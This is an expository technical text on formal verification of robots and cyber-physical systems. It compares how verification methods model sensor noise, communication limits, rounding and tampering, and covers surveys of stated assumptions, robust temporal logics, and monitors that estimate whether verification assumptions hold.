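| Method | Noise | Limited bandwidth | Finite precision | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic model checking | Add | Add | Add | Add |
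| Timed automata | Add, on a coarse grid | Delay built in; add rounding and loss | Add for data; extension for clocks | Add |
| Hybrid-system logics and reachability | Add | Add | Add, as bounded error | Add |
| Signal temporal logic, for monitoring | Built in, as a margin | Rounding built in; extension for lost readings | Built in, as a margin | Extension |
| Probabilistic model checking | Built in | Add | Add | Add; extension if the tool also builds the controller |
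| Event-B and TLA+ | Add | Add | Add | Add |
| Symbolic protocol analysis | Extension | Loss and reordering built in; extension for delay in seconds | Extension | Built in for messages |
| Neural network verification | Built in | Rounding built in; extension for delay and loss | Extension in most tools | Built in, within the input range |

Of the methods in the table, only probabilistic model checking has probabilities built in. For the others, the noise column refers to bounded noise, and these methods must be extended to assign each error a probability.

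A linear temporal logic formula describes the runs of a transition system, whose states can contain any finite collection of values. The modeller can therefore include both the true distance and the reported one, or add a message queue, a 16-bit number or a variable that an attacker sets, without changing the formula. However, the model measures delays in steps instead of seconds, and every added variable multiplies the number of states.

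Timed automata have clocks, which make delay easy to express. The distance to the box can't be a clock, because it changes at a rate that depends on the robot's speed, so the modeller has to divide it into coarse steps. The clocks are also exact, so the basic definition doesn't cover a clock that falls steadily behind, as the Patriot's did.

Hybrid programs calculate with exact real numbers, so roundoff enters them in the same way as sensor noise, as a bounded error. They can also describe a rounded reading exactly. For a true distance $d$ and a rounding step $s$, the program

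$$q := 0;\ (q := q+s)^*;\ ?(|q-d| \le s/2)$$

adds the step any number of times and keeps only the runs in which $q$ ends up within half a step of the distance. That is the reading a sensor would send if it rounded to the nearest value.

The robustness value of signal temporal logic is a margin, and an engineer can compare it with any error of known size, whether the error comes from noise, rounding or roundoff. The minimum and maximum operations add no roundoff of their own, because each returns one of the numbers it receives. A lost reading has no value to compare, however, and a forged one has no limit. In a simulation, where both the true and the reported distance are available, a formula can state the assumption itself:

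$$\Box\,(|\hat d-d|\le 0.1)\ \rightarrow\ \Box\,(d>0)$$

A monitor on a real robot can't evaluate this formula because it doesn't receive $d$.

Probabilistic model checking usually models a system as a Markov decision process, in which the controller chooses actions based on the true state. If an engineer adds a noisy reading to this model and asks the tool for the best controller, the resulting controller may ignore the reading and use the true state. To build a controller that has only the reading, the engineer needs the partially observable version of the model. When the model includes tampering and the controller is fixed, the attacker can make all the choices the model leaves open, but if the tool also has to build the controller, the two sides need separate choices and the model becomes a game.

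Symbolic protocol analysis can establish only whether two messages are equal or different. It treats readings of 1.15 and 1.16 metres as just as different as readings of 1.15 and 5 metres, so it can't express that a reading is nearly right. It covers message loss and reordering because the attacker it models can drop and reorder messages, but the basic model has no durations, so it can't represent how long a message is delayed.

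A neural network verifier considers the worst input in a set, so its result covers both noise and attacks that stay within that set. To model an attacker who completely controls ten pixels, an engineer can let those pixels take any value and keep the others within a small radius of their original values. The verifier analyses a single pass through the network, so it treats a late image as just another input and does not model the delay. Most verifiers also assume real arithmetic, which leaves out floating-point rounding errors.

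### Adding errors to a drone model

TLA+ is a language, based on the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), for describing how a system's variables may change from one step to the next. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024) uses TLA to model an unmanned aircraft and its *digital twin*. The twin is a computer model that receives the aircraft's sensor data, estimates the condition of its structure and sends back commands.

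The model represents structural health as a whole number $s$ from 0 to 100. Each sensor reports

$$o' = s+\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\in\{-1,0,1\}$$

with a free choice of ε. The measured deviations that Huang and colleagues list are fractions such as 0.57 and −0.93. For a controller that compares one reading with one threshold, whole numbers are enough. A real reading of 50.57 gives the same answer as either 50 or 51, and the model allows both if the true health is 50. But a controller that looked for a reading between 50.4 and 50.6 would respond to 50.57 and to none of the modelled readings, so the proof would miss that response.

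For communication, Huang and colleagues give each wireless channel its own variable and store the messages in a queue. The receiver may take any message from the queue, so a new message can overtake an old one. They note that a channel's condition may also depend on the data it carries, because large messages can slow some channels down. Interference might also come from an adversary, and the model would then need a worst-case analysis.

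The model also leaves out probabilities and exact timing. A demanding manoeuvre damages the real aircraft with a probability of 0.01 or 0.05, but in the model the damage either happens or doesn't. Because the model includes only the order of events, a proof can show that the aircraft handles commands correctly in any order, but not that a command arrives within 0.2 seconds.

### What researchers write down

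Most of the table's entries are "add", so a proof's coverage depends largely on what the modeler chose to include. Li and colleagues drew their 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, from research on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. Forty-three papers cover verification, 36 cover control, and 25 cover methods for checking or correcting a system while it runs.

Li and colleagues used *grounded theory*, a social science method in which researchers develop categories from their material. They looked for phrases such as "given" or "provided that", then paraphrased each assumption and the guarantee it supported, and noted the stated consequences if the assumption failed. This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then developed 14 tags for assumptions and nine for guarantees, and sorted the assumption tags into four groups. They coded a sample of 10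 to 20 per cent twice to check consistency.

An assumption can have several tags, so the shares below refer to 637 tags and not to the 423 assumptions.

| Group of assumptions | Examples of what it includes | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Simplifications, accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults and attacks | 19.0% |
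| Physical | Motion, motor limits, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Sensing and perception received only about 54 tags, although many of the guarantees depend on accurate measurements. Li and colleagues had expected perception assumptions to be common in papers that promise safety, but found a smaller share of them there than in papers about performance or about whether a solution exists. One exception they mention is a paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety guarantee states a limit on missing measurements, such as an (m,k) constraint.

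The figure of 8.5 per cent may be too low, because Li and colleagues warn that they may have tagged assumptions about sensors as simplifications in the model, their broadest tag. Their selection probably contains too many papers on modelling and verification and too few on perception, and some authors may have left out conditions to save space. The survey therefore measures what researchers write down, which may differ from what engineers check before they deploy a robot.

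Security accounts for about 1 per cent of the 496 guarantee tags, or roughly five. Li and colleagues excluded security and real-time scheduling as fields, so this low share doesn't show that researchers rarely prove anything about attacks.

None of the survey's 14 assumption tags is for numerical precision, although one for faults and attacks covers tampering and one for timing covers late messages. A condition on roundoff would have to go under a broader tag, such as the accuracy of the model. The published percentages therefore don't show how often authors stated such conditions.

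Few of the recorded assumptions seem to need an unusual language. Li and colleagues tried to write each one in symbols and counted 2,299 uses of language features, mostly variables, arithmetic and ordinary logic. Temporal logics made up 3.0 per cent of these uses, and probabilities, distributions and statistics together 14.1 per cent. A limit on sensor error can usually be written as one inequality.

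### Two surveys of robots

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey 63 papers on formal methods for robots, published from 2007 to 2018. They discuss uneven sensor accuracy, blind spots and interference between sensors as reasons a robot's surroundings are hard to model, and conclude that the problem had received limited attention.

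Luckcuck and colleagues describe three ways in which papers avoided the difficulty of modelling a robot's surroundings. Some verified only the robot's decisions and ignored its surroundings, while others assumed that the surroundings were known in advance and never changed. A third group assumed that a separate component turns the sensor data into true-or-false statements such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The proof then covers what the robot does with the statement, but not whether the statement is true. Luckcuck and colleagues also note that developers often assume that the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's components, is sound.

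*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey period to 2024 and selected 181 papers from 20,764 search results. Model checking appears in 130 of them, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. To describe the robot, 117 papers use states and transitions and only 12 use differential equations. Probabilistic temporal logic appears in 21. Most of these papers therefore use languages in which the modeller has to add sensor and communication errors.

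The newer survey has no category for sensing error, communication error or attacks, so it doesn't show how many of the 181 papers included them. It counts 31 papers that apply formal methods to a robot with a machine-learning component. The yearly number rose from 2018 to a maximum of six in 2024. These counts don't separate networks that interpret camera images from networks that control the robot.

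The two surveys can't show whether robot models now represent sensors more realistically. The 2019 survey describes the problem but doesn't count the papers affected, and its table of papers lists only languages, tools and case studies. Azaiez and colleagues also caution against direct comparison because they used more sources and broader search terms. The terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the figures for all three.

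### Why modellers leave errors out

Including errors in a model makes it larger. Suppose a model of the corridor robot has 400 possible distances and 21 speeds, or 8,400 states. Adding a reported distance that may be off by up to 10 grid steps in either direction raises the number to about 176,000. Adding a queue of three readings instead, each with 400 possible values, raises it to more than 500 billion, although many of those combinations could never occur. Zamani and colleagues' model of a networked robot grew similarly when they added delays. Huang and colleagues describe their simplifications as a compromise between realism and the time that modelling and verification take.

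Another cause is the way teams divide their work. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a common design in which one layer of software runs the hardware, middleware connects the parts, and a top layer makes the decisions. A team that verifies the top layer may assume that every obstacle report is correct, while the perception team may measure how often its network is right about a single image. Both results can be valid, yet nobody has shown that the robot will detect a box in time to brake. Li and colleagues make a similar division when they treat security as a separate field.

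Modellers also have few recorded failures of a new robot from which to derive an error bound or a probability. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a model of a foraging drone that takes its probabilities and timings from small simulations. Such figures are only as accurate as the simulator. A model checker explores only the behaviour in the model, so it misses any failure that nobody foresaw, however carefully the team estimates the other probabilities.

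### Which omissions are harmless?

An omission can make a model permit more or less behaviour than the real system has. Extra behaviour doesn't make a proof unsafe, because a property that holds for every run of the larger model also holds for every run of the real system. Huang and colleagues' model of structural damage adds behaviour by allowing damage whenever its probability would be above zero, so the model can't be used to calculate how often damage occurs.

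A model that omits a sensor error also omits the behaviour that error causes. For example, a model with exact readings has no run in which the robot reads 1.25 metres when the true distance is 1.15 metres, so a proof about the model can't cover that run.

The same difference appears when a tool builds a controller. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. If the engineer doesn't state that walls stay still, the tool allows for walls that move into the robot and reports that no controller exists. This omission wastes time but doesn't lead anyone to deploy an unsafe robot. If the engineer instead forgets to state that the rangefinder can be wrong, the tool may build a controller that crashes the robot.

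Incomplete models are still useful for finding mistakes. If a modelled robot hits the box even with perfect readings, the real one can too, provided the rest of the model is accurate. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that a rough specification gives early feedback with little effort, while a proof needs a more complete one. They cite an infusion pump whose verification raised a false alarm because the specification was incomplete. Removing the alarm required a much more complicated specification.

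In one field study, researchers used a simple simulation to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs that had occurred while a robot was working in real conditions. Luckcuck and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that simple formal models might do as well. However, the researchers started from bugs that field tests had already exposed, so the study doesn't show how many a team would have found from the simulation alone.

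A proof can leave out errors that don't affect the property being proved. For example, whether a message queue overflows depends on when messages arrive, not on the numbers they contain, so a proof about overflow can ignore noise and roundoff. It can also ignore an attacker who changes the contents of messages, but not one who sends extra messages.

A large enough margin can cover roundoff error. Near 10 metres, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a micrometre apart. If the engineer rounds the robot's threshold of 1.4075 metres up to 1.41, the extra 2.5 millimetres are more than 2,000 times that spacing. A separate roundoff model would add little as long as the robot calculates each decision from a fresh reading, a condition the Patriot's clock did not meet.

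The direction of an error can also make it harmless for some properties but not others. Rounding every distance down can't cause a collision, but it may stop the robot short of its charger, so a proof that the robot eventually recharges has to account for the rounding.

When none of these arguments is conclusive, the engineer can add a small error and repeat the proof. Li and colleagues recommend that authors publish a brief analysis of this kind, showing how their guarantees change as the sensing limits tighten or loosen.

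### Stuck sensors and altered memory

Some distortions fit none of the four sources well. Suppose the rangefinder sticks at 3 metres while the robot drives on at 2 metres per second. After one second, the reading is 2 metres too long, far outside a noise bound of a few centimetres. The link delivers every message on time, the arithmetic is correct, and nobody has tampered with anything. Each message carries a new time stamp, so the robot's limit on the age of readings doesn't catch the fault.

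A proof that holds against forged readings also covers a stuck sensor, because an attacker could have sent the same numbers. Li and colleagues similarly use one tag for both attacks and ordinary failures. Modelling a stuck sensor as an attacker can be too cautious, since a stuck sensor can't adapt its readings to the robot's behaviour. A modeller who lets the reading freeze at any moment, but not take arbitrary values, may be able to prove more. Under either model, a proof that allows for only one faulty sensor doesn't cover a robot whose three rangefinders all freeze when their shared power supply fails.

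Partial failures can be harder to handle than complete ones. Luckcuck and colleagues report a study by Winfield and Nembrini of robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate through local communication. A robot whose wheels had stopped but which otherwise worked normally held the whole swarm in place. Its messages could be accurate and on time, so a model of distorted communication might not include this failure.

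A memory fault can also change a value after the controller has received it correctly. If a robot stores a distance of 1,150 millimetres as a binary number and the bit worth 4,096 changes from 0 to 1, the stored distance becomes 5,246 millimetres. A change in the lowest bit alters the distance by only 1 millimetre. A fault may also change the braking threshold, which most models treat as a constant. A threshold of 1,200 millimetres becomes 176 if the bit worth 1,024 changes to 0. Comparing three rangefinders doesn't detect this change, because all three readings may be correct.

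Even a model that reproduces a program's arithmetic bit by bit normally assumes that memory returns whatever the program stored. A modeller can add an event that flips one bit of any variable between steps. For 100 variables of 32 bits each, this adds 3,200 possible changes at every step. The proof also needs a limit on how many bits can flip before the software checks or replaces the data.

Corrupted data may have caused an incident with an Airbus A320 that led to a recall in November 2025. According to an airworthiness directive from EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, the aircraft made a limited, uncommanded pitch down and briefly lost altitude. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction of a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command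 and overload the aircraft's structure.

According to a proposed directive, also from EASA (2026), the regulator's earlier emergency order required the L103+ version of the computer and prohibited the L104 version. The US FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) likewise ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. These official accounts support the link to the computer, but only as a possible factor.

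Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) attributes the explanation that radiation altered the data to Airbus, which said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The newspaper's industry sources expected disruption to about half the global A320-family fleet and said that airlines could fix about two-thirds of the affected jets by returning to an earlier version of the software. If Airbus's explanation is right, the danger depended on the software as well as the radiation, and a safety proof for either version would have needed a model in which stored data can change between steps.

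## What is a guarantee worth when the real error exceeds the assumed one?

A guarantee alone is worth nothing when a robot's sensor error exceeds the assumed error, because the proof supports no conclusion about that case. Newer logics let an engineer specify how much of the guarantee must still hold when the assumption is violated, and monitors can warn that an assumption has probably failed.

### Five centimetres short

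At 2 metres per second, the robot from the worst-case proof accelerates only if its reading exceeds 1.4075 metres, which includes 10 centimetres for sensor error. If the reading is just above that but the real error is 15 centimetres, the true distance is about 1.2575 metres, 5 centimetres less than the robot needs to accelerate safely. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, it is 1.0525 metres from the box but needs 1.1025 metres to stop, so it hits the box at $\sqrt{2\times 2\times 0.05}\approx 0.45$ metres per second.

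When an error exceeds the assumed bound, the theorem doesn't distinguish a mild bump from a collision at full speed. The hybrid program discards every such run, so the theorem would also hold for a robot that kept accelerating after its first bad reading.

Specifications in linear temporal logic have the same weakness. Engineers usually write them as $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$, where $\varphi$ is an assumption about the environment and $\psi$ is the guarantee. An implication is true whenever its assumption is false. Suppose $a$ means "the reading is within its bound" and $g$ means "the system is safe". *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) points out that a single bad reading makes $\Box a \Rightarrow \Box g$ true even if $g$ fails as well. This holds even when the bad reading comes after the failure, so a robot that crashes today with an accurate sensor and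 gets one bad reading tomorrow still satisfies the formula.

Tabuada and Neider (2015) argue in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* that it is clearly inadequate for a guarantee to lapse entirely when its assumption is violated, because designers never know the deployment environment completely and their assumptions will inevitably fail at some point. They propose that a small violation of the assumption should cause at most a small violation of the guarantee.

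### Five truth values instead of two

To define "small" without asking the engineer for extra numbers, Tabuada and Neider count how often a condition fails. In *robust linear temporal logic*, "always $p$" has one of five values:

| Value | Behaviour of $p$ over an infinite run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | Holds at every step |
| 0111 | Fails at finitely many steps |
| 0011 | Holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
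| 0001 | Holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | Never holds |

The four digits are the ordinary truth values of $\Box p$, $\Diamond\Box p$, $\Box\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond p$. Each formula implies the next, so a 1 is never followed by a 0. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are degrees of falsehood.

*Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason for having exactly five values. Whether $p$ always holds depends on how many times $p$ fails, not on the order of the failures. Formulas built only from "always" and "eventually" can distinguish between no failures, finitely many and infinitely many, and likewise for successes. An infinite run can't have finitely many of both, so five combinations remain.

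The implication also changes. For truth values $a$ and $b$,

$$a \rightarrow b = \begin{cases}1111 & \text{if } a \le b\\ b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The implication is therefore fully true only if the guarantee does at least as well as the assumption.

The heated pool shows the difference. Its controller keeps the water between 30 and 40 °C if every reading is within 2 degrees of the true temperature. Suppose one reading is 28 °C when the water is at 24 °C. The controller adds 4 degrees, which leaves the water at 28 °C at the end of that turn, still too cold. Later readings are accurate, so the water is in range after every later turn. The assumption and the guarantee each fail once and then hold, so both have the value 0111 and the robust implication is 1111.

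A second controller compares its sensor with a spare thermometer and switches the heating off permanently at the first mismatch, so the water goes cold and stays cold. The assumption still has the value 0111, but the guarantee and the implication now have the value 0001. Both controllers are correct under ordinary linear temporal logic. The value 0001 means that the water was in range at least once despite the violation.

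### The cost, and what counting misses

Checking a formula with $n$ distinct subformulas in ordinary linear temporal logic takes an automaton with up to about $2^n$ states. Tabuada and Neider's construction for the robust version needs about $5^n$. For ten subformulas, the automaton has roughly 10 million states instead of 1,000. Synthesis remains doubly exponential, but the 2 in the inner exponent becomes 5.

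Anevlavis and colleagues reduce the bound for verification to $3^n$, or about 59,000 states in the example, for a large class of formulas with restricted nesting of implications. Their tool translates a robust formula into four ordinary ones and checks them from weakest to strongest, stopping at the first failure. In *A science of CPS robustness*, Tabuada reports that the robust check took between 1.03 and 3.5 times as long as the ordinary one on eight formulas about a telephone system. Seven of the formulas were false in ordinary logic, and the robust check gave three of them the value 0011 and the other four 0001.

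In a case study on aircraft wheel brakes, Anevlavis and colleagues start with a correct, robust design and add a fault that makes the left pedal's sensor periodically miss a press. The specification guarantees that a wheel never brakes unless the pilot presses the pedal, assuming constant power and hydraulic supply. They report that robust verification can identify a non-robust system when the supply assumption fails for a limited time, which ordinary verification can't do directly.

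Other researchers have applied the five values to related logics. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) covers properties of a system's branching futures, and *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) covers what a system can enforce by choosing a strategy. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) adds probabilities. In its example, the assumption must hold with probability at least 0.9 and the guarantee with probability at least 0.95. If the assumption fails only finitely often with probability 0.9, the guarantee must fail only finitely often with probability 0.95.

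None of these logics helps much with the robot in the corridor. One bad reading gives the assumption the value 0111. If the robot hits the box and someone then moves it back, "the distance is always positive" also has the value 0111, so the robust implication is fully true even though the robot crashed. The values would be the same after a thousand crashes, or with an error of 5 metres instead of 15 centimetres. This logic suits requirements that a system can return to after a failure, such as a temperature range. The margins of signal temporal logic measure the size of a violation but don't link a violation of the assumption to a violation of the guarantee.

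### Measuring the effect of a particular error

*Robustness Temporal Logic*, or RobTL, makes that link by comparing a system with a disturbed copy of itself. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2024), in *RobTL*, describe each version by the probability distribution of its data at every time step. The engineer supplies a *perturbation*, which specifies how and when the data change, and a *penalty* from 0 to 1 for each state. A basic formula

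$$\Delta(\mathit{exp}, p) \le \eta$$

requires that the perturbation $p$ make the behaviour worse by at most η, according to the distance expression *exp*.

The tool estimates this distance by simulation. Suppose three normal runs have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at some step, and three perturbed runs have 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. The tool sorts both lists, pairs them in order and averages the increases of 0.1, 0 and 0.3 to get about 0.13. It counts decreases as zero because the distance measures only how much worse the system gets. For the corridor robot, the perturbation could add 5 centimetres to the reading, and the penalty could be 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The distance would then be the increase in the probability of a collision.

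In the case study, an engine's controller receives the temperature over an insecure channel and starts the cooling at 99.8 degrees. A separate intrusion detector reads the sensor directly and raises a warning if the temperature exceeds 101 while the cooling is off. The engine accumulates stress whenever its temperature has been at least 100 in more than three of the last six steps.

For 100 steps, an attacker subtracts a random amount of up to 1.5 degrees from the value on the channel. The cooling may then start only when the true temperature reaches 101.3, barely above the detector's limit but well inside the range that causes stress. Castiglioni and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds for any warning limit of at least 0.06 and any stress limit of at most 0.45. This means the attack never made a warning more than about 6 percentage points more likely at any step, but raised average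 stress by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 at some step. Starting the attack at 51 different times changed the results by only about 0.001.

The printed formula for a successful attack can also be vacuously true. It contains the implication "if the temperature error is within a given range, the attack works", but requires it to hold only at some step, so a single step with an error outside that range makes the formula true. Castiglioni and colleagues' explanation requires the attack to work whenever the error is in the range, which would need "always" instead of "eventually". The measured limits don't depend on which operator is used.

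Because the distances are estimates, the tool also computes confidence intervals and returns "unknown" if a limit lies inside one. With 50 rounds of resampling, the 95 per cent intervals for the warning level were about 0.008 wide on average, and doubling the rounds hardly narrowed them. The result is statistical evidence over a limited time. It covers one form of attack, and an attacker who chose each offset deliberately might do more damage.

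The engineer also has to know the perturbation in advance. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini acknowledge this limit in *DisTL* and offer a second logic that can work from observed data. Their example, which is close to the braking robot, is a vehicle with a noisy speed sensor that has to stop at a toll booth. The specification gives a target distribution for the vehicle's final position and a tolerance. Evaluating it produces a margin between −1 and 1. By a theorem in the paper, if one system meets the specification with a margin of 0.2, a second system at a distance of 0.15 from it also meets the specification. The engineer doesn't need to know what caused the difference between the systems, but does need enough data to estimate its size.

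### Monitoring the assumptions

A robot with a safe fallback can also check its assumptions as it drives. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify a system under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption. Each monitor outputs a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds given the readings so far. A monitor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often the assumption holds. For example, when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold 80 per cent of the time.

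Suppose the robot's confidence is 0.9 that its brakes work as modelled and 0.8 that its rangefinder's error is within the assumed bound. The proof needs both assumptions, so if they are independent, the combined confidence is the product of the two confidences, 0.72. Averaging would give 0.85, which is too high. If one assumption certainly held and the other certainly failed, the average would be 0.5, although the combined confidence should be 0.

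A low product is a reason to brake, but a high one deserves some caution. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the product is $x$ and the monitors' calibration errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, both assumptions hold with probability at least

$$\max(0,\,x-e_1)\times\max(0,\,x-e_2)$$

This bound relies on the model's independence conditions. If the two monitors' confidences have a product of 0.9 and each monitor has a calibration error of 0.05, the bound is 0.85², or about 0.72. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, it is only 0.81, because the proof uses just the fact that neither confidence can be lower than the product.

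The method was tested on Mountain Car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with neural network controllers. In each case, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and the other checked whether recent readings fitted the model of motion and noise. The table compares confidence with the fraction of runs that were safe. The "largest overestimate" is the most that confidence exceeded that fraction in any of ten confidence ranges.

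| Source of the confidence | Car: average error | Car: largest overestimate | Underwater: average error | Underwater: largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two monitors alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Product, squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

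The product nearly halved the average error for the car but barely changed it for the underwater vehicle. The product's overestimates of 18 percentage points are large for a safety system. Logistic regression did better overall, but it must be trained on data from both monitors running together, so engineers can't develop the monitors separately.

Low confidence in an assumption also doesn't mean a crash is likely. If the robot misreads its distance by 15 centimetres when the box is 4 metres away, the assumption is false but the robot doesn't crash. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require assumptions whose failure usually leads to an unsafe run, so that the robot doesn't brake unnecessarily.

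### When the monitor relies on the faulty sensor

Suppose the rangefinder reads 15 centimetres too long throughout a run. As the robot approaches the box at 2 metres per second, each reading is 20 centimetres shorter than the last, as the model of motion predicts, so a monitor that compares successive readings detects no error. Another monitor that estimates the robot's position from the same readings places it 15 centimetres too far back, perhaps in a region the proof covers. If each monitor outputs 0.95, the product of the two outputs is 0.90, even though the assumption about the sensor is false.

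Calibration makes the monitor's confidence match how often the assumption held in the recorded runs. If none of those runs had a constant offset, the confidence is accurate only for robots without one. Like conformal prediction, the monitor therefore depends on the present run resembling the recorded ones.

Ruchkin and colleagues caution that treating assumptions as independent may not be conservative if their failures share a cause. When two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities too low. If each fails 10 per cent of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90 per cent of the time, but the product is 0.81. Assuming independence is dangerous when sensors are redundant and only one needs to work, because it overstates confidence. For two sensors with the same failure rates, it would give a confidence of 0.99 that at least one works, but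 the true figure is still 0.90.

A second rangefinder with its own power supply and mounting can reveal the offset. If it is accurate to 5 centimetres and the first should be accurate to 10, a difference of more than 15 proves that one of them has exceeded its error bound. An offset of 15 centimetres produces a difference between 10 and 20, so a monitor that checks for this may miss it. The monitor is certain to detect only offsets of more than 20 centimetres.

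### Why not assume a larger error?

For the robot that was 5 centimetres short, the simplest remedy is to assume an error of up to 15 centimetres and raise the threshold to 1.4575 metres. The existing proof then rules out the collision without new logic or a monitor. As before, the speed limit drops most in tight spaces. For the robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², it falls from 1.42 to 1.38 m/s in the open corridor and from 0.45 to 0.35 m/s in the doorway.

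A larger bound lets the guarantee tolerate more error, but an error of 16 centimetres still voids the new proof, as an error of 11 centimetres voided the old one. A larger bound also doesn't help with a sensor that occasionally reports 5 metres because its beam bounced off a polished surface. A bound wide enough to cover that error would prevent the robot from moving.

The engineer can instead prove a weaker property for larger errors and leave the controller alone. Suppose an error may exceed the assumed bound by up to $x$. The robot then accelerates only if the true distance is more than the exact-reading threshold minus $x$, and every pass through the loop preserves

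$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} - x$$

At the moment of contact $d$ is 0, so the speed is below $\sqrt{2bx}$. With brakes of 2 m/s², an excess of 5 centimetres limits the impact to 0.45 m/s, and 20 centimetres limits it to 0.89 m/s. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, as Tabuada and Neider wanted from a specification, but according to the size of the error rather than the number of failures. This approach requires a physical argument for each system, whereas their logic applies to any formula.

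The larger bound together with this graded result is the better choice for a rangefinder with a credible limit on its error. A monitor can't replace them when a single bad reading arrives near the threshold, because by the next reading, a tenth of a second later, the robot moving at 2.1 m/s is 5 centimetres past the last point where it could have stopped. A monitor is more useful against a persistent error, such as an offset that a second rangefinder reveals while the box is still 3 metres away.
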